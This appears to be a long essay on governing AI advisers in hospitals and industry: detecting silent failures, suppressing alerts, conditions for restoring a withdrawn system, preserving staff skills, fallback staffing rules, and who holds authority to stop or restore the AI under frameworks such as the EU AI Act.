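In a *silent loss*, advice stops or goes stale and nobody notices, whereas the pilots of flight 447 knew within seconds that something had stopped working. A deterioration score may stop updating at midnight and still be on the screen at 4 a.m., after the patient's condition has changed. If an alerting system stops working completely, staff see the same empty screen as on a quiet night.

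On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Shortly after two that afternoon, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, without the operators knowing. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators concluded that the operators "took no action" that might have contained the outage because they were unaware of the lost lines. Other companies telephoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarms.

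FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that a server had failed, so they restarted it and saw its programs running. The restart had not restored the operators' alarms, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again.

The other loss was at the regional grid operator in Indiana. Its engineers used a state estimator, software that works out the condition of the whole grid from the available measurements, so they could check what would happen if another line failed. Earlier that day, someone had switched off the tool's automatic runs to fix a data problem and forgotten to switch them back on afterward. The tool then had more trouble with its data and wasn't working properly again until minutes before the collapse.

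The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the organisation responsible for grid reliability, attributes it to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, including their failure to keep trees away from the lines. It rejects the failed alarm processor as an explanation, saying that the causes "did not result from inanimate events". Working alarms might therefore not have prevented the blackout, but without them the operators had little chance of responding in time.

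NERC's argument also applies to AI advisers. Software will sometimes fail, and the organisation is responsible for making sure somebody finds out when it does. Every score should show the time of its data. If a ward's software recalculates scores every 15 minutes, the screen could replace any score older than 30 minutes with "Out of date: assess the patient".

A separate computer can raise an alarm when new scores stop arriving. This would miss some failures, since FirstEnergy's restarted server seemed healthy. A better check covers the whole path from data to screen. The hospital could create a fictitious patient whose readings should always produce a high score, clearly labelled so that staff don't try to find the patient. If the alert fails to appear on the ward's screen, something between the record and the nurse has failed.

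Someone also has to do the checking. Airbus' *Unreliable airspeed at takeoff* reports a growing number of take-offs with blocked Pitot probes since the beginning of 2020. It urges pilots to watch the airspeed throughout the take-off run so that they can stop in time. ATSB's *Instruction and guidance for unreliable airspeed on take-off* notes that Airbus added this task to its flight crew techniques manual in 2021 and assigned it to the pilot who is not flying. On a ward, the nurse in charge could check the fictitious patient at the start of each shift.

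### Three ways to suppress an alarm

Process plants have long needed a way for people to silence alarms without forgetting them. The IEC's alarm-management standard provides for three forms of controlled suppression, and each has an equivalent for an AI adviser.

| Form | Who or what suppresses the alarm | How it ends | Equivalent for a deterioration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | An operator, temporarily | A time limit runs out, or the operator ends it | A nurse mutes one patient's alerts for 30 minutes |
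| Suppression by design | Logic that engineers approved beforehand | The plant leaves the stated condition | The software hides the score while a patient is in surgery |
| Out of service | An authorised person, under a written procedure | An authorised person restores the alarm | The hospital withdraws the score until it has repaired it |

Operators should be able to see a list of the alarms in each state. An incoming shift can then learn what is missing, which the operators in Ohio could not do.

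Shelving and suppression by design are restrictions, and they suit situations that people understand. The nurse knows why the patient's alerts are a nuisance, and the time limit brings the alerts back even if the nurse forgets them. If the engineers in Indiana had shelved the state estimator's automatic runs for an hour, the runs would have restarted without anyone having to remember them. But a nurse could mute the same alert every 30 minutes all night, which would in effect withdraw it for that patient without anyone's approval. The software could prompt for a second person's agreement after the third mute.

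The out-of-service state is right for an AI with an unexplained fault because it does not end automatically. On flight 447, the computers applied something like suppression by design to the flight directors, hiding the bars while the readings disagreed and showing them again when the readings seemed acceptable. That would have been reasonable for a known and harmless condition, but the crew did not know what had failed.

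An operator who shelves a pressure alarm can usually still watch the pressure, but a learned score may combine dozens of measurements, which nobody can watch in the same way. When a hospital borrows these rules, whoever takes a score out of service should therefore record what replaces it, as well as the reason and the date of the next review.

### Conditions for return to service

A withdrawn AI should meet four conditions before staff see its advice again:

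- the organisation knows the cause of the problem and has dealt with it;
- the AI has passed tests on recent data;
- it has run for a time on live data without staff seeing its output;
- it does not come back automatically during an emergency.

The cause matters because a fault that stops by itself can start again. Finding it may take a while, and CISA and its partners list longer recovery among the likely effects of AI whose reasoning people cannot explain. If engineers never find the cause, the hospital should decide afresh whether to admit the AI, and ask for stronger evidence.

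The tests should use data from the last few weeks, because patients, equipment and working habits may have changed since the original tests. Engineers should also replay the days that led to the withdrawal to check that the repaired score no longer produces the same flood of alerts.

The period without the AI's advice also provides unusually good data for testing its warnings, because nobody is acting on them and preventing the emergencies they predict, which would make correct warnings look false. Staff still prevent some emergencies on their own, though.

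Running the AI unseen can show things that stored data cannot, such as whether live readings arrive on time and in the right records. How long this should last depends on the number of emergencies rather than days. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance of missing none of *n* emergencies is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 10%, this falls below 5% at 29 emergencies. A ward with one emergency a day would need about a month without a miss to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 10%, but ten such wards together would need about three days. Many scores miss far more than 10% of emergencies even when they work properly. For those, the hospital has to compare the miss rate with that before the fault, which takes more cases.

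During the test, the score must be hidden from all doctors. If a few of them can open the test screen, they are receiving the AI's advice, and the hospital has returned it to service without deciding to.

Advice should not return automatically after a fault, but it can after some planned limits. TCAS, for example, starts giving instructions again as an aircraft climbs away from the ground, and crews can rely on this because they know the heights at which it happens. After a fault in the middle of an emergency, the system can show that advice is available again but keep it off until somebody asks for it. Before switching it on, that person should check that the advice is based on current data and still addresses the right question. After a longer withdrawal, whoever has authority to approve the return should also tell staff the date of the return and what has changed.

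### The cost of a slow return

A strict process for return also reduces safety. If the AI works, staff go without its warnings every day they wait for its return, and many withdrawals will turn out to have been unnecessary. Staff may hesitate to call for a withdrawal if they know the score will be gone for a month.

Before restoring a repaired score, a hospital can compare the harm the score would prevent with the harm it might cause. Suppose a working score prevents 2 units of harm a day, a faulty one causes 8, and there is a 30% chance that the fault remains after the repair. Restoring the score at once would cause an expected 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 units of harm a day and prevent 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the hospital should wait.

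Suppose it then tests the score on recent data, and a working score would pass 90% of the time and a faulty one 20%. A pass reduces the chance of a fault from 30% to about 9%. The expected harm falls to 0.7 units a day and the expected benefit rises to 1.8, so restoring the score is now better than leaving it off. If the tests take an afternoon, almost nothing is lost by waiting for them.

Ten days of unseen running would lose the hospital more, about 18 units of expected benefit. Assuming that the run reveals any remaining fault, the hospital would avoid a loss of 0.7 units for each day that staff would otherwise have taken to notice it. The hospital therefore gains from the ten days only if staff would have taken more than about 26 days to notice the fault.

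The right delay therefore depends on how easily staff would notice a fault. Nurses would notice a flood of false alerts within a day or two, so if that were the only risk, a hospital could restore the score soon after the tests and watch it closely. Missed emergencies are much harder to notice, and the missing reminders at the Brigham went undetected for years. A ten-day delay is justified if the repair could have affected which patients the score misses.

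An organisation can also reduce the harm caused by waiting. It can prepare the tests in advance, keep recent data ready and combine cases from several wards. If the review finds that the AI was working all along and only a monitor was wrong, the organisation can skip most of the unseen run. If some wards have a much weaker fallback than others, it can restore the score there first, provided those wards have the staff to check it.

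## Working safely without the AI

Every plan to withdraw an AI adviser assumes that people can still do the work without it. They need the skills, staffing, information and time to do it, and the plan can fail if any of these is missing.

Staff may lack a skill because they have forgotten it or never learned it. A nurse who joined the ward after the AI arrived may never have had to pick out the sickest patients without a score.

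There may also be too few staff to do the work without the AI. Suppose a ward has 30 patients, and a full set of observations takes six minutes per patient. With the AI, nurses examine the ten patients with the highest scores every four hours and the other 20 every twelve hours, which takes five hours of nursing time per twelve-hour shift. Without it, they have to examine everyone every four hours, which takes nine hours. Withdrawing the AI therefore requires four more hours of nursing time per shift, a third of one nurse's shift.

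Operators can lose information when the AI is withdrawn. A plant may have removed its old trend displays when the AI's screen replaced them, or the AI may have been the only tool that combined readings from several systems.

Time is the easiest of the four to overlook. In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but point out that in time-critical work the delay is itself the failure. For example, a nurse who is back to full speed after a week was still slow on the first night without the AI.

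### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence that AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

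In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

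The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
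|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with a drop at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

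If a centre judged its AI by comparing days with it (the last row of the table) to days without it, it would have credited the AI with a gain of about 3 points, even though doctors found less on both kinds of day than before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. However, the differences between the AI days and the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

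### Why the cause is uncertain

More than the AI changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that this extra work could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors tired or short of time. Other changes that came with the AI, such as new ways of organising the work, could have had the same effect, and nobody measured them. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

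Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the detection rate still fell. They could not adjust for factors they had no data on, such as how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

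The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never received the AI. A fall at those centres over the same six months would have pointed to some other cause. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a milder explanation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. For a hospital planning to withdraw the AI, a lost skill and a changed habit differ mainly in recovery time, since doctors can probably drop a habit sooner than they can rebuild a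 skill.

### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

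| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the measure excludes the smallest polyps.

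The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days and used AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. A hospital that has just switched off its AI is closer to the Polish situation, because its staff were relying on the AI until then. The Norwegian figures average results over as many as 260 examinations per doctor after the AI was removed, so a poor first week might not show up in them.

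According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single Japanese centre also found no decline in doctors' performance in unaided examinations. The research team included people who had developed the AI. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, patients were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed. If the AI does distract doctors from cancers, a hospital that tracks only the adenoma detection rate would not notice.

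These studies make a modest short-term drop in unaided performance plausible, but they don't prove a lasting one. While the dispute continues, a hospital can plan for the drop by regularly measuring how well its own staff work without the AI.

### What pilots retain and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and some of their skills have lasted better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. Only two of the pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group's handling of the aircraft was mostly sound. They stayed on course in 47 of 48 arrivals flown with both off.

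The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying by hand requires. All 16 had trained to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, but none still practised it. Only one completed the test without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

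The researchers also secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures, and then made instruments fail. Pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but often did not work out what. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots did not check it against the others and strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off.

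The study had no earlier results for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so it cannot prove that automation caused the errors. However, pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors. This fits the researchers' view that people keep skills like navigation by actively following what the automation does.

Handling skills also fade to some extent. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. This is compatible with the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, because a pilot can lose precision without making a large error.

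An AI adviser mostly takes over noticing, comparing and diagnosing. These skills are more like the pilots' navigation and fault-finding than their handling of the controls, so an organisation should expect them to fade without practice. It should not rely on staff to report the loss. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled at instrument flying, but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

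Evidence on control-room operators is thinner. In a 2022 review, Klostermann, Conein and colleagues wrote that little is known about what slows skill decay in highly automated, high-risk industries. Much of the research uses simulations. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), Frank and Kluge taught 240 people a simulated process-control task to compare ways of refreshing the skill. Such experiments can compare training methods, but people who learned a task in the first week of a study may forget it differently from operators with 20 years' experience.

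### Keeping the fallback ready

The most direct way to preserve a skill is to schedule work without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing some routine work or simulation with the AI off and keeping separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. No trial has yet shown that this prevents skill erosion in colonoscopy. The finding about recent practice suggests that a short session every week would work better than a full day once a year.

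If the AI helps, practising without it on real patients means missing some adenomas. If the Polish difference of about 3 percentage points is taken at face value, a centre that did 100 of its 1,000 yearly examinations without AI would miss adenomas in about three more patients a year. Practising on recorded or simulated cases avoids this.

Aviation authorities favour practising manual flying both in simulators and on real flights. EASA's non-binding bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about manual flying with passengers aboard, and asks airlines to consider workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience first.

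Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on ordinary flights. Some pilots also avoid it because they fear that the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations. Less experienced pilots practise manual flying the least. A hospital that measures how staff perform without the AI could create the same fear, so it should keep practice results out of staff appraisals.

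Practice also has to vary. In the Boeing 747 study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the failures no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones. Refreshers can be simple, though. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2022), even watching a video can help people recall a skill, although less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises.

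Hospitals already hold downtime drills for failures of their electronic records, in which staff switch to paper forms, printed medicine lists and telephone calls for an hour or a shift. These drills should also include the loss of the AI, since a cyberattack could disable both. Unlike a skills test, a drill also shows whether there are enough staff and whether they can find the information they need. The most useful result is how long staff take to assess every patient by hand. A drill on a quiet weekday with extra staff reveals little about how the hospital would cope on a Sunday night. The main reason to hold drills is that they expose faults, as there is little evidence of their effect on patients.

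Independent instruments protect against losing information. Airliners carry standby instruments in case the main displays fail, and a ward can keep manual blood-pressure cuffs. But the five pilots who never looked at the other altimeters did not benefit from them, so training should make cross-checking a habit.

A minimum staffing rule sets the smallest crew allowed to run an operation. Nuclear regulators, for example, set one for control rooms. An organisation with an AI adviser should base its minimum on the work people would have to do without the AI. If it bases the number on a normal day with the AI, the minimum crew will be too small when the AI is unavailable.

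### Rules for operating with equipment missing

Airlines and nuclear plants have rules that set in advance how long they may operate with broken equipment and what they must do in the meantime.

Regulators approve a master minimum equipment list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser. For each item, the list gives the number that must work before departure, what crews or engineers must do to compensate for a broken one, and the deadline for repairing it. Common deadlines are three, ten and 120 days. If a safety-related item is not on the list, it must work before the aircraft can leave.

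An airline may be able to dispatch an aircraft with a broken autopilot, which EASA's bulletin gives as one reason pilots need to be able to fly by hand. But the aircraft normally has to stay out of the airspace between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically and need automatic height-keeping. It can still carry passengers, but it flies lower and burns more fuel.

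The list applies before departure. A nuclear reactor runs for months at a time, so its rules must cover equipment that fails during operation. In the United States, limiting conditions for operation set the minimum working equipment a reactor must have to run. If a plant no longer meets a condition, its operators must take a specified action within a specified time or shut the reactor down.

Under the standard US operating rules for a common type of reactor, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to restore it, though some plants have longer. If the plant misses that deadline, operators must shut the reactor down within six hours and cool it within 36. If both generators are out, they have two hours to restore one. Operators must also test standby equipment on a schedule and treat a generator that fails its test as unavailable, even if nobody has needed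 it. An organisation could likewise treat a fallback for its AI as unavailable if staff have not practised it for six months.

The time limits exist because risk accumulates. If working without a safeguard adds a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each day, it adds about 0.3% over three days and 3% over 30 days. An organisation might reasonably accept the risk for three days but not for 30.

### Applying the rules to an AI adviser

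The 30-bed ward can use both kinds of rule. Without the AI, each patient needs 18 minutes of observations per shift. The ward already spends five hours on observations, and nurses could free up two more hours for a few days by postponing paperwork and training. All the limits in this table are invented.

| Situation with the AI off | Work that continues | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The extra nursing time is available | All 30 beds | Ten days, then a review of staffing |
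| No extra staff; nurses postpone other work | 23 beds | Three days |
| No extra staff; the postponed work is now due | 16 beds | Until extra staff arrive or the AI passes its tests |
| Nobody on the shift has practised in six months | Current patients only | Two hours to find a nurse who has |

Because the ward cannot send seven patients home at once, it would postpone planned admissions and let the number fall as people left. In the meantime, someone, perhaps a manager with nursing training, would have to cover the missing two hours per shift. Closing beds also harms people waiting for them, so the hospital should compare that harm with the risk of stretching its nurses further.

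The plan is harder to carry out if the whole hospital withdraws the AI. Twelve such wards would need four extra nurses on every shift, and could not borrow them from one another. The hospital should therefore plan its reserve of nurses for losing the AI on every ward at once.

As a time limit on working without the AI approaches, managers may want to restore it before testing is finished, a risk that mostly does not arise with a generator. When the limit is reached, the rule should require the operation to reduce its workload, never to switch the AI back on. If drills show that staff do equally well without the AI, as the experienced Norwegian doctors apparently did, no limit is necessary.

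### When no fallback is left

Some organisations will have no fallback. They may have cut the staff who used to do the work, or the AI may do something that nobody ever did by hand. Suppose an AI at a chemical plant monitors 8,000 sensors for early signs of pump failure, which no team of people could do. Before it had the AI, the plant overhauled every pump each year. It now does so every three years because the AI gives early warning. Switching the AI off would leave the plant with less protection than it had before it had the AI.

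Stopping the operation is the safest choice when it can be stopped safely. Chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that should work without the AI, and a screening clinic can postpone its appointments. Intensive-care units and the power grids that hospitals depend on cannot stop. Even when a plant can stop, shutting it down and restarting it are demanding tasks that operators rarely practise.

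Keeping an AI adviser whose reliability is in doubt can be right when stopping would cause more harm and the AI is probably still better than nothing. The organisation should then restrict it to advice that staff can check, add people to do the checking, and set a date to review the decision. For example, a plant that uses an AI to monitor its pumps could keep using the warnings but stop treating the absence of a warning as evidence that a pump is sound, and send engineers to inspect the most dangerous pumps first.

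If a simpler tool without AI exists, keeping it in reserve is usually better than either. A hospital can use NEWS, and the plant can set a fixed vibration alarm on each important pump. A grid operator can forecast tomorrow's demand from the same day last week, adjusted for temperature. These tools will miss things that a good AI would catch, but their errors are easier to understand, and if they have their own data, they can keep working when the AI fails.

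Having a simpler tool in reserve also lets an organisation withdraw an AI on weaker evidence. Suppose the expected harm per day is 1 unit with a working AI, 10 with a failing one, 6 if the operation stops and 3 with the reserve tool. By the threshold calculation for withdrawal, stopping is justified only when the chance that the AI is failing exceeds 56%, but switching to the reserve tool is justified above 22%.

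The simpler tool needs upkeep as well. Someone has to pay for its sensors, test it and make sure that new staff can use it, even though it may not be needed for years. The plant should arrange this before it lengthens the time between overhauls, and a hospital should do so before it cuts nursing posts, because engineers or nurses who have left may take months to replace.

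## Who may limit, stop or restore the AI

A hospital has to decide in advance who may admit an AI adviser, restrict it, stop it immediately and restore it. Otherwise, even with good triggers and a well-practised fallback, a faulty score can stay on its screens all weekend because nobody on duty has permission to remove it. The people who hold these powers need to know enough to use them well, be able to act in time, and have little to gain from a bad decision. Hardly anyone meets all three requirements for all four powers, so the hospital should divide the powers among different people.

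### Dividing the four powers

Deciding whether to admit an AI adviser is rarely urgent and requires several kinds of knowledge. Nurses know how the ward works, data scientists can judge a vendor's figures, and lawyers can read the contract. A committee can bring them together. The manager who proposed the tool should give evidence to the committee but not make the decision.

One well-informed person can tighten a limit on the AI, for example by hiding a score for patients on dialysis, since this removes advice. Loosening a limit exposes new patients to the advice, so it amounts to a small new approval and should go back to the committee.

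When something goes wrong, stopping the AI is urgent, and the person who notices the problem is often at the bedside. That person may know little about the model, but a quick review can correct a mistaken stop.

Restoring the AI's score requires new evidence. A manager who is short of nurses may want the score back too much to judge it fairly, and the person who stopped it may want to be proved right, so someone else should approve its return.

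| Power | Who should hold it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Admit, or loosen a limit | A governance committee | Weeks |
| Tighten a limit | The system's named owner | Hours |
| Stop at once | Any user for their own patients, the person in charge for a ward, the owner for the whole hospital | Minutes |
| Restore | A reviewer who neither proposed the system nor stopped it | Hours after a mistaken stop, longer after a real fault |

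This division makes advice easier to remove than to add, which is appropriate when the fallback is good. When the fallback is weak, as at the plant with 8,000 sensors, a second person should have to agree before anyone stops the AI.

### Committees and named owners

At UCI Health in California, vendors first answer a long questionnaire about privacy, transparency and bias, and data scientists and AI researchers help to check the answers. The proposal then goes to a committee that includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*

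A broad oversight group is well equipped to approve a tool but can't convene in the middle of the night. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises giving oversight groups real authority and having them meet often enough to keep pace with AI. Even a weekly meeting is too slow for an emergency, since a score that updates every 15 minutes can change up to 672 times per patient between meetings.

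Committees also depend on the evidence people bring them. WakeMed in North Carolina starts new tools in small pilots among "engaged clinicians", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* This is a sensible way to find early faults, but keen clinicians may catch errors that busier or less interested colleagues would miss, so their approval is weak evidence for the whole hospital.

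A named owner knows the system well and can act the same day. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends two owners for each tool, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology. Even a tool bought from a vendor needs a technology owner inside the hospital.

Owners are often the people who championed the tool, which makes them slow to give up on it. Joyce and colleagues therefore want a separate governance team to oversee the team that deploys the tool, with no members in common if possible. Owners also change jobs and go on holiday, so each needs a deputy who can be reached at night.

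If the system has two owners, each may expect the other to act, so the hospital should let either of them stop it without waiting for the other.

### Stop authority for front-line workers

Toyota's factories are a well-known model for giving any worker the power to stop the production line. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the end of the current work cycle. Pulling the cord is easy because it brings help and usually causes little disruption.

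A ward could copy this by letting any nurse hide a patient's score with one click, which also alerts the nurse in charge. The control has to work directly, because if the nurse in charge must call a technician, who then asks a manager for approval, only the manager can decide to stop the AI, whatever the policy is.

Front-line staff should not be the only people who can stop the score, because missed emergencies are hard to notice from the bedside. The owner receives the figures for the whole hospital, so is better placed to stop the score for missing emergencies.

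### Vendors and regulators

A vendor knows how its model works and can compare failures at hundreds of hospitals. If an update introduces a fault, the vendor may be the first to find out and the only one able to remove it everywhere at once. But the vendor earns money while the system runs and doesn't know whether a particular ward has enough nurses to manage without it. Except in the worst cases, the vendor should send an urgent warning and leave each hospital to stop the system.

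Hospitals also need a contractual guarantee that they can switch the system off without the vendor's help. Joyce and colleagues add that vendors should highlight version changes that may affect patient safety. Without that notice, a vendor could in effect replace an approved system with one the committee had never seen.

A regulator has no sales to protect and can order a stop that neither the vendor nor the hospital wants. But it is slow and far from the ward, so the absence of an order is poor evidence that a tool is safe in a given hospital. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, similarly warns against treating permission to sell a tool as proof that it is safe in a particular setting.

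Some tools have no regulator that could limit or stop them. Joyce and colleagues note that several federal agencies in the United States share responsibility for clinical AI, and that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside federal regulation.

### What makes human oversight real

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. The researchers define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough.

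People can monitor an AI adviser well only if they have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. They can intervene only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and there is something practical they can do.

The nurse needs *evidence* beyond the score itself, such as the age of its data and whether this week's alerts are unusually numerous.

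The nurse also needs time to check the AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, concludes that a nominal human check is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, have no time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations. If a hospital has 400 alerts a day and each proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 33 hours a day.

*Competence* means knowing both the clinical work and how the AI tends to fail. Few people know both well, which is a reason to share oversight among several roles. Using the AI can also erode the skill needed to oversee it.

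*Power to act* means that the nurse can remove the advice without asking anyone.

Finally, there must be *no penalty* for acting. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. Extra work is a less obvious penalty. On the 30-bed ward described earlier, switching off the score adds four hours of nursing work to each shift, and the nurse who switches it off has to face the colleagues who do that work. Reserve staff therefore make it easier both to stop the AI and to work without it.

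Even if each of the five conditions holds on most shifts, all five may hold together on only a minority of them. If each held on 80% of shifts, independently of the others, all five would hold on only 33%.

### Oversight at three speeds

Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs as they appear. People in the systemic layer look for patterns across many cases and can change or suspend the system. People in the compliance layer enforce regulations and contracts.

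In the framework's example of AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist may override a result or stop displaying the AI's output. A governance committee may limit the AI to certain patient groups. A clinical lead may suspend it for the affected uses and report the problem to the vendor. Regulators may withdraw approval.

In air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors already have authority to ignore the AI's recommendations, disable a malfunctioning system, move work between sectors and call technical staff. Control rooms record every action, so investigators can later examine a decision to stop the system or keep it running. Controllers can stop a system in moments, but software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before going into use.

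The framework also describes weaknesses in this arrangement. Controllers may be too busy to oversee the AI, and it may be unclear whether the controller or the supervisor should act. A control room can reduce this uncertainty by letting either of them stop the system and requiring whoever does so to tell the other.

Insulin delivery is a harder case. The systems that Gaube and colleagues describe adjust a diabetic person's background insulin automatically, which is control, and recommend extra doses, which is advice. The patient can reject a recommendation or switch off the automation at any time. Clinicians review the records about every three months, and manufacturers send software updates.

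The patient formally has more power than most nurses or controllers, but may be unable to use it. The automatic part often works while the patient sleeps, and severe low blood sugar, the emergency in which a stop is most needed, can cause seizures or unconsciousness. Parents, other carers or school nurses, some without medical training, may have to act instead. Alarms help, but patients who hear too many may start to ignore them.

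These examples show how to allocate authority, but they don't test whether the framework reduces harm. The researchers filled in the templates themselves, and they list evaluating oversight as an open problem.

### When nobody can oversee the AI

Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight is sometimes impossible. For example, they say real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. They leave open what society should do where meaningful oversight can't be achieved.

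This is reportedly almost unheard of in air traffic control. Many organisations have a basic backup that is just good enough to land every aircraft safely as soon as possible if the main systems become unusable. When studies or investigations reveal conditions in which people can't oversee the system, safety staff inform regulators, ask developers to redesign it and tell controllers to restrict operations.

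If nurses have 30 seconds to respond to an alert and checking it takes five minutes, a stop button on the ward gives them almost no protection against a wrong alert. The hospital's committee should therefore decide beforehand whether nurses should follow the alert, as pilots follow TCAS collision-avoidance instructions, or never see it. Keeping the button and calling it oversight would be worse than admitting that no check exists, because managers might then relax other safeguards.

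### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. A button that halted an adviser's software but left old scores on the screen would probably not bring it to a safe state.

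Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

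Article 26's standard for suspension, "reason to consider", is lower than proof, which fits the argument for stopping an AI that is probably still working properly. But the article makes no exception for a deployer without a fallback. A hospital that can't work without its AI might have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients unprotected. The article also leaves the hospital to decide which employee orders the suspension.

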